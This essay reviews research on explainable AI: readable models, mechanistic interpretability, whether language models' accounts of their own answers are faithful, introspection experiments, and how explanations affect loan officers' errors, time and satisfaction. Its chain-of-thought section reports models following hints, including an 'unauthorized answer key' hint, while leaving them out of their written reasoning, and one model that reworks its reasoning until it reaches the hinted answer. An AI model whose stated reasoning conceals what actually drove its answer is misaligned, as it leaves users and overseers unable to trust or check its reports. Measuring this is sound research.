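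A published model can also be too large to follow. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, distinguish transparency from explainability and say that only explainability leads to understanding. They illustrate this with decision trees of different sizes. A decision tree is a series of questions about the input, where each answer determines the next question. If every applicant answers ten yes-or-no questions, the tree can have 1,024 different endings. Few people could take in the whole tree, but any applicant could follow the ten answers that led to their own refusal. Burkart and Huber count this path as a local explanation, and extracting it is clearly worthwhile here.

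The objection also applies only where a readable model performs well enough. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) concludes that, in a complex environment, a system that performs well enough for practical use cannot have an explanation that is both interpretable to people and completely faithful. A completely faithful explanation describes the system's whole behaviour and distinguishes it from every other system. A readable model would be such an explanation of itself, so it could not also perform well enough in a sufficiently complex environment.

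Rudin has not yet encountered a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and interpretable results helped the team correct the data. The two positions are compatible if problems like this one are simple enough for a readable model. In that case, Rudin's objection applies to much of lending and criminal justice but probably not to systems that write text or recognise images.

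### Empty and misleading explanations

Critics can also object that the definition counts too much as an explanation. Under a generous reading of the broad version that Phillips and colleagues use, a bank's statement that "We refused your application because it did not meet our criteria" would qualify. Experimenters call text like this a placebic explanation because it has the form of an explanation but gives no useful information.

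False explanations are arguably worse. Rudin proposes that researchers call approximations to a black box's predictions "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of "explanations". Rudin also criticises saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a classifier relied on, because they don't show what the classifier did with those parts. In one example, the map of the evidence that a picture shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the same picture's map for a transverse flute. Afroogh and colleagues put "explanation" in quotation marks, partly because such outputs may not meet the standards of scientific explanation.

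However, whether an output is an explanation is a separate question from whether it is a good one. A wrong diagnosis, for example, is still a diagnosis. If only faithful outputs counted as explanations, an auditor would have to test every output for faithfulness before knowing whether it was an explanation.

Phillips and colleagues deal with quality separately, in four principles for explainable AI. A system should supply explanations, users should be able to understand them, and the explanations should be faithful. The fourth principle is that the system should operate only under the conditions its designers built it for and when it is sufficiently confident.

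*In Terms of Explainability* uses a stricter definition, which requires an explanation to contribute to someone's understanding. This could exclude empty text. The sentence about unmet criteria, for example, would not be an explanation to an applicant who had already assumed as much. But whether a text was an explanation would then depend on the reader. An experimenter comparing useful explanations with useless ones could not say which participants had received an explanation until after measuring what they understood.

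Despite the objection, the broad definition is therefore still useful for deciding what to evaluate. It would make a poor legal requirement on its own, since a lender could meet a duty to "give an explanation" with one meaningless sentence. Rudin's worry about the word "explanation" is also reasonable where a judge or a defendant will read it. A court could label an approximation of COMPAS "summary of predictions" on the screen, and researchers could still test it as an explanation.

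### Explanations inside a neural network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that some explanations exist before anyone produces them. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a neural network's internal activity to try to work out how it computes its outputs. Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Explanatory View Hypothesis, this is possible because networks "contain implicit explanations which can be extracted and understood".

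Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with treating a network as an oracle, whose predictions people can believe only because of its track record. Networks can generalise, which means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. They argue that to do this, a network has to pick up regularities in the data, and that it develops internal structure as it does so. They compare this structure to the equation for an idealised pendulum, which lets anyone who knows the starting conditions work out every later position without storing a list of them. They accept that networks also memorise some answers or rely on bundles of faulty shortcuts, so the account inside a network will not always be interesting.

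They call the ideal account of a network's behaviour, in terms of its own internal structure, the ur-explanation. It consists of computations over representations, which are patterns of activity that stand for something in the input. They give three criteria for a representation, adapted from earlier work by Harding. Suppose the bank's black box is a neural network, and a researcher suspects that one pattern represents missed payments:

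- Information: the pattern correlates with missed payments closely enough for the researcher to train a simple classifier to detect them from it.
- Use: removing the information from the pattern makes the network perform worse at its task.
- Misrepresentation: copying in the pattern from an applicant who missed payments makes the network more likely to treat a clean record as a bad one.

If the ur-explanation exists, researchers can test an explanation against more than the network's outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's. For instance, the bank could calculate its score in either of two ways:

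| Calculation | First step | Second step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × income − 5 × missed payments | 10 × 2.5 = 25 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 25 − 10 = 15 |
| 5 × (2 × income − missed payments) | 2 × 2.5 = 5 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 × 3 = 15 |

The two calculations give every applicant the same score, so no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish them. The statement "The bank worked out a deduction of 10 points for missed payments" describes a step in only the first calculation.

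Ayonrinde and Jaburi then define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that meet four conditions. Each statement in the right-hand column could appear in an explanation of the bank's network but would fail the condition in its row.

| Condition | What it requires | A statement that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It explains the neural network itself, apart from the software around it | "The software ran the network three times and used the lowest score." |
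| Ontic | It refers to things that really exist in the network | "The network behaves as if it had a fixed budget for risk." |
| Causal-mechanistic | It traces the steps from input to output without gaps | "Applicants with missed payments are usually refused." |
| Falsifiable | Some possible observation could show it to be wrong | "The network gave every factor its proper importance." |

The first condition excludes some familiar kinds of explanation, such as reading a model's written reasoning, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi count as a system-level explanation. A language model on its own only assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The system people use also selects the tokens and may run searches or call other programs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that model-level explanations may be insufficient when a system involves several models or complicated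 processing around them.

A defender of the separate-output definition can accept nearly all of this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "implicit explanation" is close to ISO/IEC's "rationale", and they say that researchers still have to extract it. An auditor would receive a diagram, pseudocode or a paragraph, any of which is separate from both the network and its decision.

Extraction also involves choices that the network does not determine. Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's existing concepts and goals. Guaranteeing that a system is safe requires more precision than roughly adjusting its behaviour. Tools such as sparse autoencoders, which are commonly used to find the concepts in a network's activity, also rely on the assumptions that only a few concepts are active at a time and that their representations add together in a simple way.

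The objection does refute a narrow version of the definition, in which the AI system itself must give the explanation. A bank's network that returns only scores gives no explanation, but a researcher who traces its computation could explain a refusal better than any letter the bank's software might write. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* avoids the problem by allowing the explanation to come from the system itself, another system or a human expert. It adds that a system is not explainable just because an explanation exists in theory, since the people who need the explanation must have access to it.

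Whether "explanation" is the right word for what is inside the network depends partly on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability would be intractable without it. If the conjecture is false for some network, its ur-explanation would accurately describe its behaviour, but no human could follow it. ISO/IEC would not call that an explanation, and it would not help the refused applicant.

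## Is a language model's account of its answer separate from the answer?

When the bank runs SHAP on its scoring model, one program produces the refusal and another produces the explanation. A language model produces both, one token at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt and on everything written so far. Suppose a loan officer gives a chatbot the applicant's file and asks whether to lend, and why. A single process produces the whole reply, "Refuse, because the applicant has missed two payments", and only the reader divides it into an answer and an explanation.

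Under the separate-output definition, one system can produce both the answer and the explanation, but someone must be able to tell them apart. How easy that is depends on where the explanation appears.

### After the answer, before it or in place of it

The loan officer might ask only for a decision, receive "Refuse", and then ask why. This is the easiest case for the definition because the explanation comes too late to have affected the decision, and the officer could have stopped after the first reply.

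The model might instead write out its reasoning and then decide. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought, and developers train "reasoning models" to produce it at length. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats it as a different form of explanation from free-text reasons for a prediction. The reasoning becomes part of the input for the decision, and different reasoning could have led to a different decision, so the text is part of the process it seems to describe.

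In tutoring, the main output is itself an explanation. If a student asks how to add 36 and 59, the model might write that 6 and 9 make 15, so you write down the 5 and carry the 1. That text completes the task without any other output, and it explains addition rather than the model's behaviour. Under the separate-output definition, an explanation of this output would be a further text about why the model taught carrying instead of another method.

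A language model can explain a correct method for reaching an answer without having used that method itself. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the internal activity that researchers traced in its model Claude as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the total roughly while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

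This example shows that a mismatch can happen, but not how often. It comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, where Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) write that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from those successes.

### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's statement about its own answer cannot report how the model produced that answer. If O is the answer and E is the explanation, the argument has three steps:

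1. To produce E, the language model simply runs again, predicting one token after another.
2. A real account of how O arose would have to draw on facts about that process, such as the training data, the model's parameters or its activations, which are the numbers the network computes along the way.
3. If the model has no access to those facts while it writes E, then E cannot reflect them.

Sarkar thinks that a language model's explanation has no connection to the mechanism that produced its answer, even when one prompt asks for both, as in "What is the capital of France? Explain your answer". Asking for an explanation may affect the answer, and even improve it, without creating that connection. Sarkar calls such explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

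The practical danger is that people treat a model's explanation as a check on its output. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real. This reply was the same kind of output as the first, so there was no more reason to believe it.

Sarkar still sees a use for exoplanations, since they can help people evaluate an answer. Someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula mostly needs to know what the formula does, and the model can explain that without describing itself.

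This objection is about whether E is faithful, not whether it is separate from O. If Sarkar is right, E is entirely distinct from O. E could still be an explanation in ISO/IEC's sense, because it could express a justification. Sarkar thinks that even "justification" implies more introspection than takes place, but ISO/IEC's definition doesn't require introspection.

The argument is weakest at the "if" in its third step. A language model that explains an earlier answer can draw on more than the words of that answer. Lindsey and colleagues describe how attention layers in these networks move information between token positions. Internal activity from when the model produced "Refuse" can therefore influence what it writes later in the same conversation. Experiments are needed to determine whether this leads to accurate explanations.

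### Can a model report its own internal states?

A correct self-report does not prove that a model has special access to itself. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses the example of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. A model can write a sentence and then correctly report whether its temperature was high. But when the prompt asks for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reports a high temperature whatever the setting. A different model can also estimate the temperature equally well from the same text.

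*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that rules out guesses of this kind. The researchers trained GPT-4o to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary agents, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each agent had random weights, from −100 to +100, for five attributes such as ceiling height. The training data contained the agents' choices but never the weights. The researchers then used the model's new choices to estimate the weights it was actually using, and asked it in separate conversations how heavily it weighed each attribute.

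The reported weights correlated with the weights the model used at *r* = 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match. Reports from GPT-4o without the training correlated at only 0.10, so common sense about condos could not explain the result. When Plunkett and colleagues also trained the model on examples of accurate reports, the correlation rose to 0.74 for agents not in those examples.

These reports contain information about what drives the model's choices, although even a correlation of 0.74 accounts for only about 55% of the variation in the weights. The experiment doesn't show that the model examines its decision process while reporting. Training could have stored a preference for high ceilings that influences both the choices and the reports.

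*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) looked for such a common cause inside an open model, Qwen3-32B. Early in training, the model's choices matched the intended preferences well (0.82), but its reports matched its own choices poorly (0.25). Later, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, even though the training never included self-reports. Doing the task well therefore did not guarantee that the model could describe its choices accurately.

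The researchers then built 32 pairs of models, one accurate and one inaccurate at self-report, and estimated how much each internal component contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. This is evidence that accurate reports and the choices they describe partly share a cause. Atkinson and colleagues call a report grounded if it arises from the process it describes, and they distinguish grounded reports from those that are merely accurate.

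In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested grounding by adding a pattern of activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the internal activations of Claude models and asking whether they detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on Sarkar's argument, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and then asked about it. Claude normally said the word was an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that word, Claude accepted the word as intended. That reply was false, since Lindsey had put the word there. Still, the change in Claude's reply shows that a model's account of an earlier output can depend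 on the internal activity that preceded the output.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that detecting an injected concept amounts to introspection. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often classed these trials as injections. The models also failed to tell the two kinds of interference apart when offered both as possible answers. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual, though the researchers could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

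*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces open models' detection of injected disturbances to internal features that respond to the disturbance and suppress a default answer of "No". With several prompts, the models never reported an injection on trials without one. These findings are compatible with the criticism by Singh and colleagues, because a mechanism can detect disturbances reliably without identifying where they came from.

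These experiments refute the claim that a model's statements about itself can never depend on the relevant internal states. They give much less support to the explanations people get in ordinary use, because the best results come from models trained on narrow sets of choices, and Lindsey notes that introspection still usually fails. A loan officer who reads a model's explanation, "I refused because of the missed payments", still can't tell from the sentence whether it is true.

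### Reasoning that shapes the answer

Reasoning written before the answer avoids part of Sarkar's argument. Someone who multiplies two large numbers on paper can show how they got the result without introspecting, because they used the written working to get it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) represents faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt to the reasoning and from there to the answer. But the prompt can also affect the answer directly. If the loan file contains a note that the branch manager wants a refusal, the model might write two paragraphs about missed payments and then refuse because of the note.

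One way to test this is to change the model's reasoning and see whether its answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. The answers depended on the reasoning considerably more in some tasks than in others. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that when DeepSeek-V3.2 judged whether short texts were positive or negative, its reasoning steps were necessary to the answer only 14.1% of the time. Telling the model to explain why each step was necessary produced more steps, but raised the figure only to 15.4%.

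A step in the reasoning may have affected the answer even if removing it leaves the answer unchanged, because the other steps may be enough to produce the same answer. Under the bank's formula, an applicant with $2,500 a month and three missed payments scores 10. Removing one missed payment raises the score to 15, which still means refusal, although every missed payment lowered the score. If the answer does change, the reasoning affected it, but the reasoning may still leave out something else that did.

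Researchers change the prompt to find influences on an answer that the model's written reasoning omits. Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. They biased the prompts, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority or by putting the correct answer to every worked example in the same position. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning did not mention the cause.

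In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the design to reasoning models, using multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's mentioned it 39% of the time.

Young then tested 12 open models on 498 questions, with similar hints that all pointed to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model gave some other answer without it and the hinted answer with it. This happened in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the hint:

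| What the hint claimed | Influential hints acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% |

The absolute figures vary between studies and between methods of classification. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of influential hints in Young's study, against 39% in Anthropic's. Young thinks more explicit hints, a different judging standard and updates to the model may all have contributed. A second method of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. The two studies therefore do not show that reasoning became more faithful between 2025 and 2026.

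Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For each model, they chose 60 science questions that it answered correctly at least half the time. A simple hint stated a wrong answer outright. A complex hint required a calculation, such as (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and 2 stands for option C.

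The researchers measured how often a model followed a hint without acknowledging it, and subtracted how often it chose the same wrong option with no hint:

unfaithfulness = rate of unacknowledged following − rate of choosing that option without a hint

With simple hints, scores ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, most models scored close to zero, and GPT-5.5 fell to 0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but almost always wrote out the calculation. Dhoot and colleagues take this as support for an earlier proposal by Emmons and colleagues that a model's written reasoning can omit the real basis for its answer when the model could have answered without that reasoning, but much less easily when the model needs to write it out to reach the answer.

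The experiment cannot show whether a model ignored a complex hint because it couldn't solve the hint or because working through the hint openly made the model less likely to use it. Necessity also doesn't fully explain why the models wrote out the calculation, since they usually did so even when they could have done it without writing. Dhoot and colleagues conjecture that training encourages this habit. If so, further training could also remove it.

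Training changed the reasoning of OLMo-3, a model whose developer publishes copies from several stages of training. After training on example responses, OLMo-3 often wrote that its own calculation gave one answer and the metadata gave another, then adopted the hinted answer in the metadata. After the next stage, which used pairs of better and worse responses, it more often reworked the problem until it reached the hinted answer. The share of followed hints that it did not acknowledge rose from 43% to 57%.

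Hint experiments give good evidence of cause because the two prompts differ only in the hint. If the answers shift towards the hint across many questions, the hint caused the shift, and reasoning that leaves it out is incomplete. The experiments are less conclusive about a single answer, which might have changed on a second attempt even without the hint. They also don't show that reasoning is faithful when it does mention the hint, because it could still leave out other reasons or include made-up ones.

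### Summaries of the reasoning

Some products show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full reasoning. The summary is another output, and it can mislead users if it describes the reasoning poorly or if the reasoning itself is unfaithful. Suppose the manager's note influences 100 refusals, and it appears in the reasoning for 70 of them but in the summary for only half of those. The loan officer then learns about the note in only 35 cases. A summary could also add a sensible reason that was never in the reasoning.

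The hint studies above measured reasoning text, so their results do not carry over to summaries. Young, however, used a rough keyword search to compare the reasoning with the final answers. The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the answer text in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but a four-option multiple-choice question gives a model little reason to discuss hints in its answer. Either way, someone who reads only the answer misses most of the evidence that the hint mattered.

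### What has to be specified

The separate-output definition still applies to a language model if someone can say which part of its text fulfils the task and which part is about that output. The division depends on what the user asked for. If a student wants the sum of 36 and 59, then 95 is the main output and the working may explain it. If the student wants to learn how to add, the working is the main output.

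It is also necessary to say what the text is supposed to explain, because that determines how to test it.

| Text | Separate from the main output? | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation requested after the answer | Yes | Whether the factors it names affected the answer |
| Reasoning written before the answer | Yes, as text, but it can also help cause the answer | Whether the answer depends on it, and whether it leaves out other influences |
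| Summary of the reasoning | Yes, and separate from the reasoning too | Whether it matches the reasoning, and whether the reasoning is faithful |
| A tutor's explanation of a subject | No, it is the main output | Whether it is correct and suits the student |

When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, researchers need to change the controlled experiments that the definition makes possible. If they stop the model from writing reasoning for the loan officers who are not meant to see it, they may also change its decisions. They should instead generate each decision and its reasoning once, then hide the reasoning from half the officers. The same precaution applies when a single prompt asks for both an answer and an explanation, since asking for the explanation can alter the answer.

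An auditor can test faithfulness by changing the factors given as decisive in the model's reasoning and checking whether its behaviour changes to match, a method described in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026). If the chatbot attributes a refusal to two missed payments, the auditor can submit the same file with a clean record. A second refusal would show that the missed payments were not decisive. An approval would show that they mattered, but the auditor would still have to remove the manager's note from the original file to find out whether it mattered too.

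## Why and how are explanations judged by errors, task time and satisfaction?

Tests of faithfulness compare an explanation with the system it describes. Researchers can also give explanations to people using the system and measure whether they make fewer errors, finish tasks sooner and feel more satisfied. The same test works for an attribution, a counterfactual or a paragraph written by a chatbot, because it measures how the explanation affects the people who read it.

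### Explanations serve a purpose

The argument for judging explanations by their effects is that people want them for a purpose, so an explanation is good to the extent that it serves that purpose. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) starts from the principle that someone with a given end ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers that end. The end depends on what needs explaining, who wants to know and why, and these should determine the choice of method, such as LIME or a counterfactual.

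For example, an applicant with no technical knowledge who asks why the bank refused the loan needs a broad account of how the inputs led to the decision. Buchholz therefore rules out a detailed description of the system's internal processes for this applicant, though it might suit one who is curious about machine learning. The applicant's goal matters too. Buchholz thinks a counterfactual can help someone contest a refusal but is a poor guide to getting the loan, because it ignores how changing one thing in the world affects others. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job, for instance, might get another refusal if the bank's model also counts years in the current job.

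Errors, task time and satisfaction are natural measures when the goal is to help someone make decisions with an AI system, but other goals need other measures. Buchholz's account doesn't single out these three. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports on a 2025 seminar where researchers discussed how to evaluate explanations. The participants considered the joint performance of person and AI irrelevant to auditing. An auditor needs to understand the system, so explanations should be faithful, similar for similar inputs and available for as many cases as possible.

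Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, reach a similar position by asking when people need an explanation. People need one when designers cannot fully specify what they want. A bank may want its model to be fair without being able to reduce fairness to a formula. Explanations can then help people notice problems that the model's formal objective leaves out. Nobody needs an explanation from a system that sorts letters by postal code, because people either know from experience that it works or can tolerate its mistakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim would judge an explanation by how it helps with the task, for example by helping people find errors, discover new facts or discriminate less.

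Counting errors requires a correct answer for each case, but explanations are most needed where nobody can define the correct answer completely. A bank can see whether its borrowers repaid, for example, but as Stumpf and colleagues point out, it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. An experimenter can use past loans with known outcomes, but the results may not hold for the kinds of applicant the bank turns away.

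### Errors, time and satisfaction as parts of usability

The ISO standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018, first published in 1998) defines usability as the extent to which particular users can achieve particular goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a particular context. Errors, task time and satisfaction match these three parts of usability.

| Part of usability | Meaning in the standard | Measure for an explanation |
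|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | How accurately and completely users achieve their goals | Errors in users' final decisions |
| Efficiency | The resources used in relation to the results | Time, compared with the number of correct decisions |
| Satisfaction | How well users' physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations | Ratings on a questionnaire |

Effectiveness includes completeness, so a loan officer can't increase it by leaving the hardest applications undecided. Efficiency relates resources to results, so time alone doesn't measure it. An officer who approves everyone without opening the files is fast but not efficient. ISO also lists effort, money and materials as resources.

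The standard treats usability as an outcome of use, not an attribute of the product. The same attribution may help an experienced loan officer with ten minutes to spare but not a new one with a queue of customers, so a result from one group of users may not apply to another. The three measures concern only the user. The standard has a separate category for harm, which can affect other people, such as the loan applicant.

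### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three levels of evaluation, which differ in how closely the test resembles the explanation's real use.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task, or a shortened version of it. The bank would have its own loan officers decide applications, then count their errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend including explanations written by people as a baseline, since a colleague's note might help an officer more than any attribution. This level gives the most direct evidence, but experts' time is expensive and there may be few of them.

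Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that people without special training can do. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or work out what change to the input would produce a different output. This method suits general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they have little time.

Predicting the model's output is a proxy task, an artificial test used in place of the real task. A participant who predicts that the bank's model will refuse an applicant scores a point if it does, even if the applicant would have repaid. Someone could therefore get every prediction right without noticing a bad decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim list how to simplify a task without losing what matters about it among the open problems.

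Functionally-grounded evaluation scores explanations on a formal property, such as how few features they mention, without testing them on people. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate when earlier experiments have shown that the property helps people. It can also be reasonable if a method is still immature or if testing it on people would be unethical. But a score for brevity is not evidence that an explanation is useful unless someone has shown that brief explanations help.

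### Designing the experiment

Randomly assigning loan officers to see the AI's recommendation with or without an explanation isolates the explanation's effect. A third group, which decides the same applications without the AI, shows whether the AI helps. The bank could add a fourth group that sees a placebic explanation, to find out whether the content matters or just the presence of some text.

The bank also needs to know how the AI alone scores on the same applications. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) note in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies found improvements from explanations only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the best team. In that situation, anything that persuades people to accept more of the AI's recommendations can raise their accuracy, but letting the AI decide would raise it further. They therefore tested for complementary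 performance, where a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone.

Stumpf and colleagues describe a study design set in intensive care. One bed is free, and a nurse has to choose which of ten patients to admit. The nurse first chooses without help, then sees the AI's ranking of the patients by urgency and makes a final choice. One group sees only the ranking, while two others also see counterfactuals or feature attributions. The AI is right in 80% of cases, because lower accuracy might make the nurses unrealistically suspicious of it. Stumpf and colleagues would also report results separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

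No group in this design works entirely alone, but the nurses' first choices show how well they do without the AI and when it changes their minds. However, people who have already committed to an answer may respond differently to advice. If loan officers will normally see the recommendation as soon as they open a file, the bank should test that arrangement as well.

The experimenter counts errors by comparing each final decision with the correct answer. The two kinds of error are overreliance, which is accepting the AI's output when it is wrong, and underreliance, which is rejecting it when it is right.

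The experimenter can time each case from when it appears to the final decision, including any time spent reading the explanation. *Measures for explainable AI* also suggests counting how many cases users need before they reach a set standard. This could reveal an explanation that slows people down at first but helps them learn to use the system well.

For satisfaction, Hoffman and colleagues provide a scale of seven statements, which users rate from 1 to 5 after working with the system. The statements cover whether the explanation:

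- tells the user how the system works
- is satisfying
- has enough detail
- seems complete
- tells the user how to use the system
- is useful for the user's goals
- shows how accurate the system is.

People who saw no explanation can't rate one, so this scale can compare two kinds of explanation but can't show whether having an explanation is better than having none. To test that, researchers need to ask every group the same questions about the system as a whole. The scale also measures how well people feel they understand the system, and Hoffman and colleagues warn that someone can feel satisfied with a fragmentary or mistaken understanding. For example, a loan officer might give the highest rating to the letter about employment stability.

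### A worked example

Suppose the bank tests an AI on 100 past applications, each with a correct yes-or-no answer. The AI is right on 80, and loan officers working alone are right on 65. Because there are only two possible answers, an officer who rejects a wrong recommendation is always right.

| | AI without explanations | AI with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 60 | 72 |
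| Right recommendations rejected (underreliance) | 20 | 8 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (overreliance) | 10 | 18 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 10 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 74 |
| Seconds per case | 40 | 50 |
| Correct decisions per minute | 1.05 | 0.89 |

The explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 74% but nearly double overreliance. With explanations, the officers do 9 points better than they would alone and 6 points worse than the AI would alone, so there is no complementary performance. An officer who accepted every recommendation would be right 80% of the time.

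With explanations, the officers also stop distinguishing correct recommendations from incorrect ones. They accept 90% of both, whereas without explanations they accept 75% of the correct ones and 50% of the incorrect ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. By that standard, the explanations make the officers worse at using the AI, even though their accuracy improves.

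The gain in accuracy from explanations depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose it had been right on only 70 applications, and the officers had still accepted the same percentages of right and wrong recommendations. They would have been correct on 67.5 applications on average without explanations and 66 with them, so the explanations would have reduced accuracy. The bank could predict this reduction if it had separate results for right and wrong recommendations.

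We can learn more about what the explanations did from the officers' first answers. Suppose the officers who have the AI also start out right on 65 applications, with both they and the AI right on 52 and both wrong on 7, and that no officer changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

| Before the officer sees the recommendation | Cases | Correct in the end, without explanations | Correct in the end, with explanations |
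|---|---|---|---|
| Officer and AI both right | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Officer wrong, AI right | 28 | 8 | 20 |
| Officer right, AI wrong | 13 | 10 | 2 |
| Officer and AI both wrong | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 74 |

With explanations, the officers correct 12 more of their mistakes but give up 8 more of their right answers. Two measures that Raees and Papangelis describe separate these effects. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right. For the officers, it rises from 8 in 28 (29%) to 20 in 28 (71%). Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong. It falls from 10 in 13 (77%) to 2 in 13 (15%).

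The table also shows that an officer who accepts a wrong recommendation hasn't always been misled by it. Without explanations, the officers accept 10 wrong recommendations, but 7 of these match mistakes they had already made. In the other 3 cases, the recommendation leads them to change a right answer to a wrong one. With explanations, this happens in 11 cases. Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, proposes reporting both how often people accept wrong recommendations ("accept-on-wrong") and how often they change a right answer to a wrong one ("changed-to-wrong"), because overall accuracy doesn't show either.

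Lee also proposes comparing the pair's result with the score it would get by always choosing the better of the person's first answer and the AI's. That score is 93 here, because both were wrong in only 7 cases. With explanations, the officers still fall 19 short of it. These explanations don't help them recognise whether to believe their own first answer or the AI's.

### Putting a price on errors and time

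With explanations, the officers decide a larger share of applications correctly but make fewer correct decisions per minute. The bank can't tell whether that is an improvement without deciding how much weight to give time and each kind of error.

Suppose all the AI's wrong recommendations are to lend to people who won't repay, and the only right recommendations that officers reject are to lend to people who will. Overreliance then produces bad loans, and underreliance produces wrongful refusals. Over the 100 applications, the explanations cause 8 more bad loans, prevent 12 wrongful refusals and take an extra 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes:

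net benefit = 12 × cost of a wrongful refusal − 8 × cost of a bad loan − 17 × cost of a minute

If a bad loan and a wrongful refusal each cost $1,000, and a minute of an officer's time costs $1, the explanations save the bank $3,983. If a bad loan costs $2,000 instead, the bank loses $4,017 by using them. If we ignore time, the explanations are worthwhile only if a bad loan costs less than 1.5 times as much as a wrongful refusal.

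Time makes little difference here because lending errors are expensive. For a task such as labelling online comments, it could determine whether the explanations are worth using. If each mistaken label cost $1, four fewer errors would save $4, while the extra time would still cost $17.

The prices assigned to errors and task time also depend on who sets them. Wrongly refusing a loan may cost the bank only the interest it would have earned, but the applicant may lose a home. Satisfaction also needs a price, or at least a minimum below which the bank would not use the explanations.

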